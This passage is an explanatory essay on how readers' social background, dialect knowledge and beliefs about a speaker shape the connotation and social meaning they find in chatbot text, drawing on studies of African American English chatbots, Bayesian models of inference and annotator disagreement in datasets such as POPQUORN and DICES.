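# How Readers' Social Background Shapes What Generated Text Connotes, and What Follows for Bias in Language Technology

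## Literal meaning, connotation and the reader

Two readers can agree on what a machine-written sentence states and still disagree about what it suggests. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) recruited 498 speakers of African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English spoken mainly by Black Americans, and gave them two chatbots to help with a quiz about two short videos. One chatbot wrote in AAE and the other in Standard American English (SAE), the variety that American schools teach and that people expect in formal writing. Where the SAE chatbot began an answer with "Of course, I think it's", the AAE chatbot began with "Fa sho, I feel like it's". In the comments afterwards, one participant called the AAE chatbot "very relatable". Another wrote that some Black people do speak like that, "but here it feels insulting".

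Both participants were judging the chatbot's manner over ten such openings, not that single line. Neither complained about the literal content, which in both versions means "yes, and here is my best guess". Race and dialect cannot explain their disagreement, since the study admitted only people who identified as Black American and reported using AAE frequently.

Three questions are easily confused here: what a reader perceived, whether the reader's social group explains that perception, and whether anyone was harmed. The word "insulting" is good evidence of what one participant perceived, but it is no evidence that AAE speakers in general perceive the same thing. Further argument is needed to show that a demeaning portrayal is a harm in itself, which the field calls a representational harm.

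### Denotation and connotation

The denotation of an expression is its literal content, what a person who uses it claims to be the case. Its connotation is what it suggests beyond that, including attitudes, associations and evaluations. Friends of a woman who never gives way in an argument might call her "strong-willed", while people who negotiate with her might call her "pig-headed". Both words denote stubbornness, but the first conveys approval and the second disapproval. Bertrand Russell joked about this pattern on BBC radio in 1948: "I am firm, you are obstinate, he is a pig-headed fool."

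Connotation can also come from how a sentence arranges its facts. Trott, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *(Re)construing Meaning in NLP*, point out that "Chuck bought a car from Jerry" and "Jerry sold a car to Chuck" describe the same transaction but put a different man at the centre of it. They also recount an experiment by Fausey and Boroditsky in which people read descriptions of an accident. Readers of "She had ignited the napkin" blamed the woman more, and wanted her to pay more, than readers of "The napkin had ignited". Unlike the car sentences, these two differ in what they literally state. "She had ignited" names a cause, so some of the extra blame may come from the denotation. The border between denotation and connotation is blurred in places, though few people would have trouble recognising that "pig-headed" insults by connotation.

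Logicians use "connotation" and "denotation" in an older sense. Kennington (2026) explains in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* that John Stuart Mill called the attributes a word implies its connotation and the things it applies to its denotation. For Mill, "dog" connotes the properties of dogs and denotes the actual animals. Connotation in this sense does not include attitude, so "strong-willed" and "pig-headed" would have much the same connotation. Work on bias in language technology almost always uses the everyday sense.

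### Sentiment, implicature and social meaning

Researchers have long built software to score sentiment, the positive or negative tone of a text, but that scale does not capture connotation. "Fa sho" and "Of course" are about equally agreeable, so a difference in sentiment does not explain why the participant felt insulted. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that positive and negative examples in ordinary text often also differ in topic, wording, audience and context, so it uses pairs of texts that keep the event fixed. Without such a control, a sentiment score can change because the subject changed, or stay the same while the connotation turns from friendly to mocking.

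Implicature is what a speaker means without stating it. In the standard example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party and Barb answers, "I have to work." She means that she is not going, but Alan has to infer this from his question and what he knows about parties and work, because her sentence does not literally mean it. Barb could have blocked the inference by adding that she might be able to leave early.

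A word can carry a connotation that the speaker does not intend. Someone who uses "pig-headed" without knowing that it is insulting will still sound contemptuous to listeners. This matters for generated text because readers will find warmth or mockery in it whether or not a language model means anything by its sentences. Some readers also imagine a person behind the text. One of Basoah's participants disliked the idea of an AI using AAE "especially if it is being programmed by someone who isn't Black".

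That participant was responding to social meaning, the part of connotation that covers what a way of speaking suggests about the speaker, the addressee or a group. "Pig-headed" conveys a judgement about the person it describes but suggests little about the speaker, whereas "fa sho" suggests a lot about the speaker, at least to readers who have learned from experience who uses it.

### AAE and SAE

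The grammars of AAE and SAE have equal standing. In their screening questions, Basoah and colleagues gave the sentence "Ah 'on know what homey be doin" and translated it as "I don't know what my friend is usually doing". AAE uses the verb "be" to mark habitual action, where SAE needs an adverb such as "usually". A speaker can use this "be" incorrectly in AAE, just as a speaker can get a tense wrong in SAE.

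The two varieties differ in prestige. One participant wrote that the SAE chatbot sounded like "an intelligent being" and that the AAE chatbot sounded as though it did not know "how to speak proper English". This was a minority view in the study, since the researchers filed only eight comments under "improper". But it came from people who speak AAE themselves, which suggests that some AAE speakers also rank SAE above their own variety, even though this ranking disadvantages them.

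GPT-4 produced the AAE lines in this experiment by translating them from SAE, and the researchers kept a line if at least four of five reviewers, drawn from all demographic groups, associated it with AAE. "Yo, I'm kinda sure it be" passed, although one of the questions it was paired with was about the colour of a woman's watch, and habitual "be" looks out of place in a statement about a one-off fact. A participant who found the chatbot insulting may have been objecting to a poor imitation of AAE rather than to any use of AAE by a chatbot, but the comments do not show which.

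### How a model produces text, and where ratings come in

A language model produces text one piece at a time, each piece being a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for every possible next piece based on the text so far. The software picks one of the likelier pieces, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. To train the model, the developers' software adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its predictions fit an enormous body of human writing.

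Kennington connects the general approach to the linguist Firth's idea that you know a word by the company it keeps. An early method counted the common words among the five before and the five after each occurrence of a word. In a textbook illustration, "apricot" and "pineapple" both appear near "boil", "sugar" and "water", while "digital" and "information" appear near "data" and "function". The two fruits therefore have similar counts, which differ from those of the computing terms.

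Current models do far more than count neighbouring words, but they learn connotation in a similar way. If people mostly write "pig-headed" when they are complaining about someone, a model trained on their writing will tend to produce the word in complaints. Counts of neighbouring words do not record who wrote a sentence or who was meant to read it. A modern model can infer some of this from style and subject, but only to the extent that the text contains clues.

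Training a model to predict text is not enough to make a useful chatbot, so developers add preference training, which adjusts the model to produce answers that people rate or choose as better. Typically, a person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, whose scores stand in for human preferences. They then adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

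Annotators are readers whom companies and researchers pay or recruit to label or rate texts. An annotator follows a set of instructions to mark a text as toxic or harmless, for example, or to score its politeness from 1 to 5. When several annotators see the same text, dataset builders often merge their answers by majority vote or averaging. If three annotators find a line friendly and two find it mocking, a majority vote records it as friendly, and the merged labels given to a model in training leave out the other two answers. In preference data, a comparison often has only one annotator, so the dataset can't show whether other readers would have disagreed.

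### Measuring agreement

Researchers who do keep the separate answers usually report how well the annotators agreed, and a common measure is Krippendorff's alpha. It compares the disagreement they observed with the disagreement that chance alone would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when observers agree fully and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through the case of two observers, Meg and Owen, who each mark ten items with a 0 or a 1. They agree on six items and so mismatch 40 percent of the time. Fourteen of their twenty marks are 0s, so pairs drawn at random from those marks would mismatch 44.2 percent of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.40/0.442, or about 0.095, which is barely above chance.

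Alpha also depends on how the analyst treats the scale. Another of Krippendorff's examples has four observers, twelve items and five possible values. The same ratings give an alpha of 0.743 if the analyst treats the values as unordered categories and 0.849 if as evenly spaced numbers, because small disagreements then count less than large ones. Alphas from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the analysts treated their scales in the same way.

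Alpha can also fall below 0, which indicates systematic disagreement, as *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) notes. Differences in connotation could produce this, as an artificial example shows. Suppose two annotators from each of two communities read a long list of texts. Each community finds half the texts friendly and the other half mocking, but the two communities disagree on every text. Alpha is 1 within each community but about −0.33 for all four annotators together, because four of the six possible pairs of annotators disagree on every text, while chance would produce only about three. Alpha is low here even though no annotator was careless. With real ratings, a low alpha alone does not show whether the annotators were careless, the instructions were vague, or the readers really did take the words differently.

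### Why the field assumed one meaning for everyone

Alpha measures reliability. In Krippendorff's account, its purpose is to establish how far a set of data can be trusted, so disagreement counts as a defect. This view suited a field whose tasks mostly had right answers. Trott and colleagues observe that many applications, including question answering and summarization, had dealt only with "objective information content", meaning relatively uncontroversial facts that a system could extract from a sentence and store in a database. Such facts, like a flight's departure time, do not depend on who is reading.

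In *The Importance of Modeling Social Factors of Language* (2021), Hovy and Yang traced the habit of treating language as message content alone to early research on information retrieval, which aimed to turn text into quantities and make it searchable. This simplification made statistical modelling possible and led to products, such as search and machine translation, that worked well enough to sell. Hovy and Yang compared it with the assumption in economics before the 1970s that people act rationally, which allowed simple models but hid much of how people decide. They added that linguists and philosophers, unlike engineers, had long modelled language as a social construct.

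They list seven factors that the engineers had left out: the speaker, the receiver, the relation between them, the context, social norms, culture and ideology, and the goal of the communication. Some of the examples concern the speaker, as when machine translation makes a young German woman sound like an elderly American man. Others concern culture. North American English speakers commonly say "please" even to close friends, but in Arabic-speaking cultures the same courtesy can come across as awkward or rude, even though the literal meaning of the request is the same.

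Hovy and Yang wrote that large language models could not deal effectively with the difference between a message to a company president and one to a best friend. That claim is now dated, because current chatbots make that adjustment on request. Their entry on the receiver is less dated. They noted that a writer who addresses the public writes for an "imagined" audience, and illustrated what can go wrong with a message that outsiders find toxic but close friends find perfectly appropriate. A single toxicity label for that message can match only one group's judgment.

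## How readers infer social meaning from wording

The friends and the outsiders in Hovy and Yang's example judge the same message differently because the friends have seen many such messages and know what the writer means by them. The outsiders have only the words, and have to guess from them what sort of person would write like that, and why. Most people who read a chatbot's answer are in the outsiders' position. Linguists have a fairly detailed account of how people make such guesses.

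### What a form points to

Smoke is a sign of fire because people find the two together. Philosophers call this kind of sign an index, and linguists speak of indexicality when a word, pronunciation or spelling points to the kind of person or situation that people associate with it. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) gives the example of "pop", which Midwesterners tend to call fizzy drinks where many other Americans say "soda". Using the word is therefore some evidence that a speaker comes from the Midwest.

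Once people notice such a pattern, they can use it. A screenwriter can have a character ask for a pop to make her sound Midwestern, and this will work even on audiences who have never been to the Midwest. Linguists call the plain link between "pop" and Midwesterners a first-order index, and the publicly known association built on it a higher-order one. The association can persist after the facts behind it have changed. As Zhou and colleagues recount, people describe "authentic" Pittsburghers as unpretentious, hospitable and fond of sports. That style originally pointed to the city's immigrant, working-class history, but many residents now work in hospitals and universities.

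Readers differ in which of these layers they know. Someone who grew up among people who say "fa sho" has heard it from relatives, teachers, friends and rivals, in good moods and bad, while someone who knows it only from films and comedy sketches has mostly learned what screenwriters think such speakers are like. Zhou and colleagues make a similar point about researchers who search the internet for facts about cultures. What people write about a group mainly records the writers' picture of it and leaves out whatever nobody thought worth mentioning.

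One form can also point to several things at once. The sociolinguist Penelope Eckert calls the range of meanings that a form can carry its indexical field. Her best-known example is the letter t in American English. Most Americans soften the t in "water" almost to a d, and a speaker who pronounces it crisply can come across as educated, careful, prissy or annoyed. Eckert explains that such meanings accumulate in conversation. A listener connects a way of speaking with whatever stands out about the speaker at that moment, and each such judgment slightly adjusts the listener's idea of why people talk that way. If that is right, two people who have heard the crisp t from different speakers will associate it with somewhat different meanings.

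Eckert (2012) argued that a feature like the crisp t has a range of possible meanings, which the rest of a person's style narrows. The crisp t suggests learning when the speaker is lecturing in a tweed jacket, and anger in the middle of a quarrel.

Spelling can convey some of what a voice conveys in speech. "Fa sho" and "for sure" have the same denotation, but readers imagine different speakers from the spelling alone. In *Variation is the Norm*, Lutgen, Plum and colleagues (2026) stress that spelling can signal identity as well as correctness. They study Luxembourgish, which has an official spelling that schools do not systematically teach, so people spell it in many different ways. Readers presumably learn little about a Luxembourgish writer from an unofficial spelling, because so many people use them. In English, where schools drill the standard, readers notice departures from it more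 and look for a reason.

### One style as help and as mockery

Elaine Chun spent fifteen months observing students at a multiethnic high school near a military base in Texas. Part of her dissertation, *The Meaning of Mocking* (2007), concerns a way of speaking English that students associated with Asian immigrants, with missing articles, blunt commands and unusual intonation. As Zhou and colleagues summarize the finding, a child may speak this way to help her immigrant parents understand her, while a student may do so to mock a classmate.

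Chun's detailed example of helping is set in the school cafeteria. A Filipina student, whom Chun calls Big Dog, sometimes ate lunch with a group of Korean immigrants and felt uncomfortable there. She noticed that she would "start to speak broken English" so that they could understand her. She said she would ask for things by saying, for example, "Pass ketchup" and then, after a pause, "Please".

Students who ridiculed immigrants drew on the same features. Chun distinguishes accommodation from mocking by the speaker's relation to the style. A student who accommodates adopts it for the moment as her own voice and treats it as worth using, while one who mocks treats it as somebody else's voice and as inferior. The words alone do not show which she is doing. Big Dog's ketchup lines may have helped someone at the Korean table, but when she repeated them to a different group of friends, she performed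 them for laughs in a story about how immigrants talk and added that she was "just kidding".

Listeners also disagreed when a boy named Hector imitated a mother's accent in a story. His friend LJ objected that the imitation was inaccurate: "She doesn't talk like that." Another listener, Valerie, objected to the imitation itself. She told Hector to stop making fun of people's mothers' accents and added that her own mother had one. LJ went on to call the story funny. Having a mother with an accent may explain Valerie's reaction, but one conversation is not enough to conclude that other children of immigrants would have reacted the same way.

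The case closest to a chatbot that writes in dialect is a student Chun calls Damon, who identified as Black, Filipino and Puerto Rican. He liked to shout greetings in Tagalog to a Filipina friend across the cafeteria. She either ignored him or told him to shut up. Damon spoke very little Tagalog and said that other students took him for "black and white", but he had picked up phrases from his Filipina grandmother and was teaching himself more from a dictionary. Chun could not settle whether his greetings were sincere imitation or mockery, and she doubted that the situation allowed a clear answer. People who see a speaker as an outsider to a language are ready to hear mockery in his use of it, whatever he feels about the language. Chun's later article *Speaking like Asian immigrants* describes such acts as falling between accommodation and mocking.

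### The inference as Bayes' rule

Damon's friend heard a greeting and had to work backward to a motive. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, describes how a reader could do this consistently:

P(motive | wording) ∝ P(wording | motive) × P(motive)

P(motive), the prior, is how likely the reader thought each motive was before seeing the words. P(wording | motive), the likelihood, is how often someone with that motive would choose those words. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The reader multiplies the two numbers for each motive, then divides each product by their sum so that the results add up to 1. Both numbers come from the reader's experience, the prior from dealings with this sort of speaker and the likelihood from how friendly and unfriendly people have talked in the past.

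Linguists have built this rule into Rational Speech Act models, in which speakers and listeners reason about each other's choices. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) gives an example with three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker who may use only one word to pick out an object says "blue". The word fits both blue objects, but a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits nothing else. In the model, a speaker who means the circle says "blue" a third of the time, and one who means the blue square says it half the time. A listener with no other information should therefore put the probability of the blue square at 0.6.

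The listener's prior beliefs can reverse that conclusion, as Scontras and colleagues point out. If the listener starts out thinking the blue circle is three times as likely as the blue square, they will still consider the circle more likely after hearing the same word, with a probability of two thirds.

The linguist Heather Burnett applied this reasoning to social meaning in what she calls social meaning games, where listeners try to identify a type of person instead of an object. In one of her examples, "workin'" suggests that a speaker is friendly or incompetent, while "working" suggests that he is competent or aloof. When a politician says "workin'", a listener who already thinks him competent will tend to hear him as friendly, while one who already thinks him incompetent will tend to take it as further evidence of incompetence.

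The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot that answers in the reader's own dialect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Dana and Eli both think a friendly chatbot would produce this wording with probability 0.2 and a mocking one with probability 0.6. Mocking can mean only that the chatbot's makers find the dialect funny. Dana has had good experiences with such products and starts out 90 percent sure that the motive is friendly, while Eli starts out 50 percent sure.

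| Reader | Prior for "friendly" | Wording if friendly | Wording if mocking | Products (friendly, mocking) | Final probability of "friendly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.18, 0.06 | 0.75 |
| Eli | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.10, 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Fay | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.30, 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Gus | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.045, 0.06 | 0.43 |

Dana and Eli agree completely about how friendly chatbots write and how mocking ones write. The wording makes both of them more suspicious, and they reach opposite conclusions only because Dana started out more trusting.

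Fay shares Eli's prior but has different likelihoods. In her experience, people use this dialect when they are being kind, and those who want to mock her rarely bother to learn it. She ends at 0.75, the same as Dana, but for different reasons. Gus trusts chatbots as much as Dana does, but he thinks a friendly one would almost never write like this, so he leans toward reading the text as mockery.

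How well readers know a dialect can affect the social meaning they infer from its use. One line from Basoah's African American English (AAE) chatbot contains a seemingly misplaced "be". A reader who knows AAE grammar may see a bad imitation and think that a respectful writer would have got it right. A reader who does not know the grammar sees only that the chatbot used the dialect.

Dana and Fay would probably give the chatbot the same friendliness rating, so the rating alone cannot show whether it came from a reader's prior or likelihoods. The cause matters to anyone who wants to change the rating. Eli might change his mind if the company convinced him of its good intentions, but it would have to raise his prior above 0.75 before he thought friendliness was the more likely motive. The same assurances would help less with Gus, who already trusts the company and objects to the wording.

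The model leaves out a good deal, including other motives the company might have. Eli may suspect that it wants to sound fashionable to sell him something, rather than to be friendly or to mock him. Suppose he gives friendliness a prior of 0.4, mockery 0.2 and salesmanship 0.4, and thinks a salesman would be as likely as a mocker to use the wording. After reading it, he would give salesmanship a probability of 0.55, mockery 0.27 and friendliness 0.18. An experimenter who offers only "friendly" and "mocking" as answers will miss the motive that Eli thinks most likely.

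A sensible reader also learns much less from a chatbot's tenth answer in dialect than from its first, because a chatbot under a standing instruction to write in dialect will do so every time. If Dana instead treated each new answer as independent evidence, her estimate would drop from 0.75 to 0.5 after a second answer and to 0.25 after a third.

Although readers do not do these sums, and the formula cannot prove that they think this way, it does predict that people will interpret the same words differently when they believe different things about the speaker. *Social identity affects imprecision resolution across different tasks* reports two experiments in which the speaker was either "Nerdy" (studious, introverted and uptight) or "Chill" (extroverted, sociable and laid-back). When participants chose the picture that matched a sentence containing a number, they interpreted the number more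 exactly if the speaker was Nerdy. They were also more lenient toward a Chill speaker when judging whether imprecise statements were true. The imagined speaker therefore affected even what participants counted as true, which is a matter of denotation rather than connotation.

Such expectations come partly from social categories. *Speaker effects in language comprehension* (Wu and Cai, 2026) reviews research on how a speaker's identity affects understanding. For example, it seems natural for a little girl to say that she cannot sleep without her teddy bear, but strange for a grown man. In Wu and Cai's account, listeners begin with broad expectations about a demographic group and refine them into a picture of the individual as they hear more.

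The listener's own group can also matter. Wu and Cai cite an experiment by Jiang and colleagues in which listeners' brain responses distinguished a confident tone of voice within about a fifth of a second when the speaker belonged to their own group. When the speaker was an outsider, that early response changed or disappeared. According to psychological research that Chun draws on, people tend to see other groups as more uniform than their own and to attribute less desirable traits to them. Both findings suggest how readers from different backgrounds could have different priors and likelihoods, but they do not show how much of the disagreement over a given text comes from this. The first finding also concerns tone of voice, which a written answer lacks.

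### "About $500"

The clearest experimental evidence that the same wording changes its social meaning with the situation concerns whether a speaker gives an exact or an approximate number (Solt, Mühlenbernd and Burbelko, 2025). *Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (Mühlenbernd, 2026) describes the experiment and uses its results to test whether models draw the same inferences as people.

The researchers recruited 371 participants online and showed each of them one of six short dialogues. In one, Jamie's bicycle has been stolen, and an insurance agent asks what it cost. Jamie answers either "The bicycle cost $500" or "The bicycle cost about $500". In another version, a friend who is casually thinking of buying a bicycle asks the question. Each dialogue came in four versions, which varied whether the number was exact or approximate and whether the setting called for precision. Participants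 rated the speaker from 1 to 7 on six traits: competent, knowledgeable, well-prepared, helpful, likeable and pedantic.

Across both settings, speakers who gave the exact number seemed more competent, knowledgeable, prepared and helpful, but also more pedantic. For every trait except pedantry, being exact helped more where the setting demanded precision. Precision made no reliable overall difference to how likeable speakers seemed, but its effect on likeability depended strongly on who was asking.

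The Bayesian account explains this difference. Someone filing an insurance claim has good reason to look up the price, so "about $500" suggests that Jamie did not bother to check or does not know. A friend asking casually does not need the exact figure, so even a well-informed, considerate person might round it. The setting changes how likely a competent person is to choose the same words. Mühlenbernd also cites earlier work by Beltrama and Papafragou, in which people rated speakers who gave irrelevant or uninformative answers as less competent and less warm. The raters' guesses about the speakers' motives accounted for the effect.

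The bicycle experiment shows that social meaning depends on context. Its analysis compares wordings and settings but not groups of readers, so it does not show whether social meaning also depends on the reader's demographics. In principle, all 371 participants could have shared the same priors and likelihoods.

The readers' ratings evidently differed, however, and Mühlenbernd's figures allow a rough estimate of by how much. On the seven-point scale, one model's ratings were typically 0.81 points from the human averages and 1.54 points from individual people's ratings. Because the squares of such distances add up, the typical distance between an individual and the human average must be the square root of 1.54² − 0.81², or about 1.3 points. His figures for the other two models give the same result. Some of that spread may come from differences between the six dialogues or from people's habits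 in using rating scales. The rest is disagreement between readers whom Mühlenbernd treated alike, and it could have any number of causes.

In two earlier experiments, reported in *Context, precision, and social perception*, Beltrama, Solt and Burnett (2023) also found that the setting affects what precision suggests about a speaker. They caution that how strongly the contrast between exact and approximate numbers stood out depended on the study's design and the presentation of its materials. The size of an effect in such an experiment is therefore a poor guide to its size for someone who reads a single chatbot answer with nothing to compare it to.

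### The argument from the missing author

Jamie is a made-up character, but participants had no trouble imagining a person who chose to say "about". A chatbot's answer has no such person behind it, at least not in the ordinary way. This suggests an argument that generated text has no social meaning at all:

1. Social meaning is information about a speaker, including what the speaker thinks of the people involved.
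2. Wording carries this information only because a speaker with a place in society chose it, for a reason, over other wordings.
3. A language model has no place in society and no reasons of that kind.
4. Generated text therefore carries no social meaning, and a reader who finds it mocking is making a mistake.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller defended the third premise in 2020, arguing that meaning is a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, so a system that learns from words alone cannot learn meaning. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands and learns the patterns in their messages well enough to pass for one of them. When the other says a bear is attacking and asks how to build a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot help because it knows nothing about bears or sticks.

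In a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, known for the phrase "stochastic parrots", Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues applied a similar view to generated text. They argued that no communicative intent lies behind such text and that readers supply its coherence, because people are used to assuming a mind behind words. They still worried that readers would find meaning in it, including demeaning meaning, whether or not anyone had put it there.

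Today's models also learn from images and human ratings, so the point about learning from words alone applies less to them. But this extra data does not give a model a home town or a social class. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a podcast script that Google's NotebookLM generated from a scientific paper, in which one host asks listeners to think about old Hollywood films, "the ones your grandma might watch". A human presenter who said this would build rapport by drawing on shared family experience. Zhou and colleagues object that the attempt at rapport fails here because the model has no grandmother.

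That seems right for listeners who know how the podcast was made. But a listener who thinks the hosts are people may well think of her own grandmother and warm to them. Whether the line works can therefore depend on who the listener thinks is speaking. This counts against the argument's conclusion that the text has no social meaning for anyone.

The second premise is the weak point. Smoke indicates fire even though nobody chose the smoke. A regional accent indicates a region even though most speakers never chose their accent and many don't know they have one. A form can work as an index only if people associate it with something and the reader knows that association. Bayes' rule doesn't require the motive to exist either, because the motives in the formula are possibilities that the reader considers. Dana and Eli can reason in the same way about a chatbot whose makers never considered the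 dialect.

Often, too, several people share the authorship of generated text. In Basoah's experiment, the researchers and their reviewers, each with their own social position, decided which AAE lines the chatbot would use. The participant who disliked the idea of someone who isn't Black programming such a chatbot was raising a reasonable question about them. Commercial chatbots likewise have staff who write their instructions and annotators who rate their answers, though readers seldom learn who these people are.

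The argument is partly right, because a reader who finds mockery in a line that nobody meant as mockery has perceived something, and many others may perceive it too. But her belief that somebody was mocking her is still false. People can often work out what a human speaker means by observing the speaker over time. The students at the Korean lunch table could watch how Big Dog behaved over several weeks and decide what she meant by talking that way. Wu and Cai's listeners also improve their picture of a speaker as they hear more. Readers have less evidence about a chatbot, since a new instruction can change its style overnight and it may write quite differently to the next person.

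### Whom readers imagine

How often readers mistake generated text for human writing depends on the setting. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), people debated online against either a human or an AI, then guessed which it was. Those who had faced an AI were right about three times in four, while those who had faced a human did no better than chance. There was weak evidence that participants more often took an opponent for a human when the text was easy to read or used words like "I" and "me".

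Readers of social media did worse. In *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (2024), men correctly judged whether replies were machine-written 44.4 percent of the time and women 41.1 percent, a small but statistically significant difference. Both studies date from 2024, and language models have improved a great deal since, so the debaters' success rate is probably too high for current systems. When a reader mistakes a generated reply for a human one, she applies all her expectations about human speakers to it, including those about social groups.

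Readers who know they are dealing with a machine still form ideas about what sort of thing it is, and these ideas are easy to influence. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) reports this effect in a survey of 470 people. A company that advertises its chatbot as a friend may therefore change what mental capacities readers attribute to it, even if the chatbot's wording stays the same. About three quarters of the participants were white and only 46 were Black, too few to examine closely whether Black readers respond differently to such advertising.

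Readers may also assign a chatbot a gender. In the experiment behind *A Cracked Mirror* (2026), participants hold five three-minute conversations with AI agents and are not allowed to ask an agent directly about its gender. After each conversation, they rate how masculine or feminine the agent sounded and give a short reason. Because participants judge only from the conversation, their reasons can indicate which features of wording they associate with men and which with women.

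Telling readers that an AI wrote a text could make them judge it more or less favourably. They might take less offence because the label rules out some motives, such as a classmate's grudge. But it also rules out what may have been the most reassuring explanation for many readers, that the writer belongs to the community whose dialect the text uses. The debate experiment cannot show which effect is stronger, because its participants formed their own beliefs about who they were facing. Whatever in an opponent's wording led them to suspect an AI could also have changed how friendly or competent the opponent seemed. To separate the effect of the label from the effect of the wording, researchers have to give everyone the same text and decide at random who sees the label. They also need enough speakers of the dialect in both groups to find out whether the label affects those speakers differently.

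## How much of the difference between readers demographics explain

Readers who have heard a dialect from different people will associate it with different things, but their reactions won't necessarily divide by race, gender or age. Few datasets record who gave each rating, which researchers need to know to test whether they do. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) cites a review of 63 offensive-language datasets, only 12 of which included detailed information about the annotators.

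The group deviation is the average difference between how one social group rates a text and how all readers rate it. If all readers rate a comment's offensiveness 2.0 on average and readers over 60 rate it 2.3, the older group's deviation is 0.3.

Most of the available ratings measure offensiveness, which only partly overlaps with connotation because a comment can also offend through its literal content. These ratings also don't show whether a text harmed anyone.

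### Reddit comments rated by a cross-section of Americans

Pei and Jurgens built POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 annotations covering four tasks. For the offensiveness task, they recruited 262 paid participants through the website Prolific, matched to the US population by sex, age and race. Each person rated 50 Reddit comments from 1 ("not offensive at all") to 5 ("very offensive"). The researchers favoured borderline comments, where they expected background to matter most. The 1,500 comments received 13,036 ratings, about 8.7 each. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.29, meaning the annotators disagreed 71 percent as much as they would have by chance.

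Pei and Jurgens then used a regression to estimate how much each characteristic raises or lowers a rating when the comment and the other characteristics stay the same. Each coefficient is the difference from a reference group, in points on the five-point scale.

| Characteristic | Reference group | Difference from the reference group |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Asian | Black +0.184; White −0.104; Hispanic or Latino −0.405 |
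| Gender | Men | Women −0.022 (not significant); non-binary −0.235 |
| Age | 18–25 | 25–29 −0.185; 30–34 −0.165; 35–39 −0.142; 50–54 −0.141; 60–64 +0.309; over 65 +0.117 |
| Education | High school | No significant differences |

Black participants rated the same comments about 0.29 points higher than White participants did. In the politeness task, Black participants tended to rate the same email as more polite than others did, so they were not simply harsher raters overall.

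These differences are less certain than they look in the regression. As Pei and Jurgens describe it, their model allows for some comments being more offensive than others but not for some people being stricter than others. It therefore treats one strict participant's fifty high ratings as fifty independent pieces of evidence about that person's group. If ρ is the share of the remaining variation that comes from people's general strictness, the margins of error for group differences should be larger by a factor of about √(1 + 49ρ). If ρ is 0.05, the margins nearly double, and the largest differences remain statistically significant. If ρ is 0.2, the margins more than triple, and no group difference in the table remains significant.

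Pei and Jurgens also compared each racial group's average ratings with the scores the same comments had received in an earlier dataset. The correlation was 0.66 for White participants but only about 0.4 for Black and Asian participants. The researchers took this as a sign that mostly White annotators had produced the old scores. They may be right, but in a sample that mirrors the US population, only about one of the 8.7 ratings per comment comes from a Black participant. A single rating is much noisier than an average of five or six, so it would correlate less well with the old scores even if the groups agreed perfectly.

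### Chatbot conversations

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem of groups with too few annotators by collecting far more ratings per text. It is also more relevant to generated text, because its annotators judged the answers of a chatbot that people had tried to provoke into producing something unsafe. In the more balanced of its two parts, 123 Americans each judged all 350 conversations on 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar matters. A single "yes" counted as that person judging the conversation unsafe. The researchers excluded 19 annotators whose work looked careless, which left 104. The other part has 990 conversations and 173 annotators from the United States and India, with 60 to 70 ratings per conversation.

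Aroyo and colleagues concluded that some demographic characteristics influence safety judgments more than others, and that annotators in a diverse pool disagree a great deal. The majority of annotators also differed from the company's safety experts on 34 percent of the 350 conversations. In nearly all of those cases, the expert had called the conversation unsafe and the majority had called it safe.

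Annotators' safety ratings of one exchange in DICES differed widely by race. A person writes, "let's look for the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the person returns. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report that 70 percent of the 23 Black annotators called this unsafe, against 36 percent of the 25 White annotators. They suggest, plausibly, that the history of racial violence against Black Americans explains the gap. Even so, seven of the Black annotators did not call the exchange unsafe and nine of the White annotators did, and race accounts for only about 11 percent of the variation in these 48 answers. Homan and colleagues also chose this exchange as an illustration, and among 350 conversations, chance alone could produce a few gaps of that size.

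Homan and colleagues' main analysis covers both parts of DICES, with 252 annotators and 1,340 conversations, and looks at combinations of characteristics. Race and gender interacted strongly, particularly for South Asian and East Asian women. Analyzing one characteristic at a time can miss such an effect, because if the women in an ethnic group are stricter than average and the men are more lenient, the group as a whole will look average. But combining characteristics makes the groups smaller, and some are already small. The finding that Indigenous annotators were especially sensitive to how harmful a conversation was depends on ten people.

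### Twenty-one countries

If nationality shapes reactions more than race or gender does within one country, an American dataset will understate the role of social background. In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight world regions to rate 4,554 social media comments for offensiveness. All the comments were in English, which all participants said they read well. At least three people from each region rated every comment. Participants also filled in a questionnaire about how much weight they give to moral values such as care, loyalty and respect for authority.

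Davani and colleagues used a measure from *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) that tests whether a group has a perspective of its own. It divides the agreement among a group's members by their agreement with outsiders, so a result of 1 means that membership makes no difference. To judge whether a higher result could be due to chance, the researchers shuffle the demographic labels among the annotators many times and count how often the shuffled groups score at least as high.

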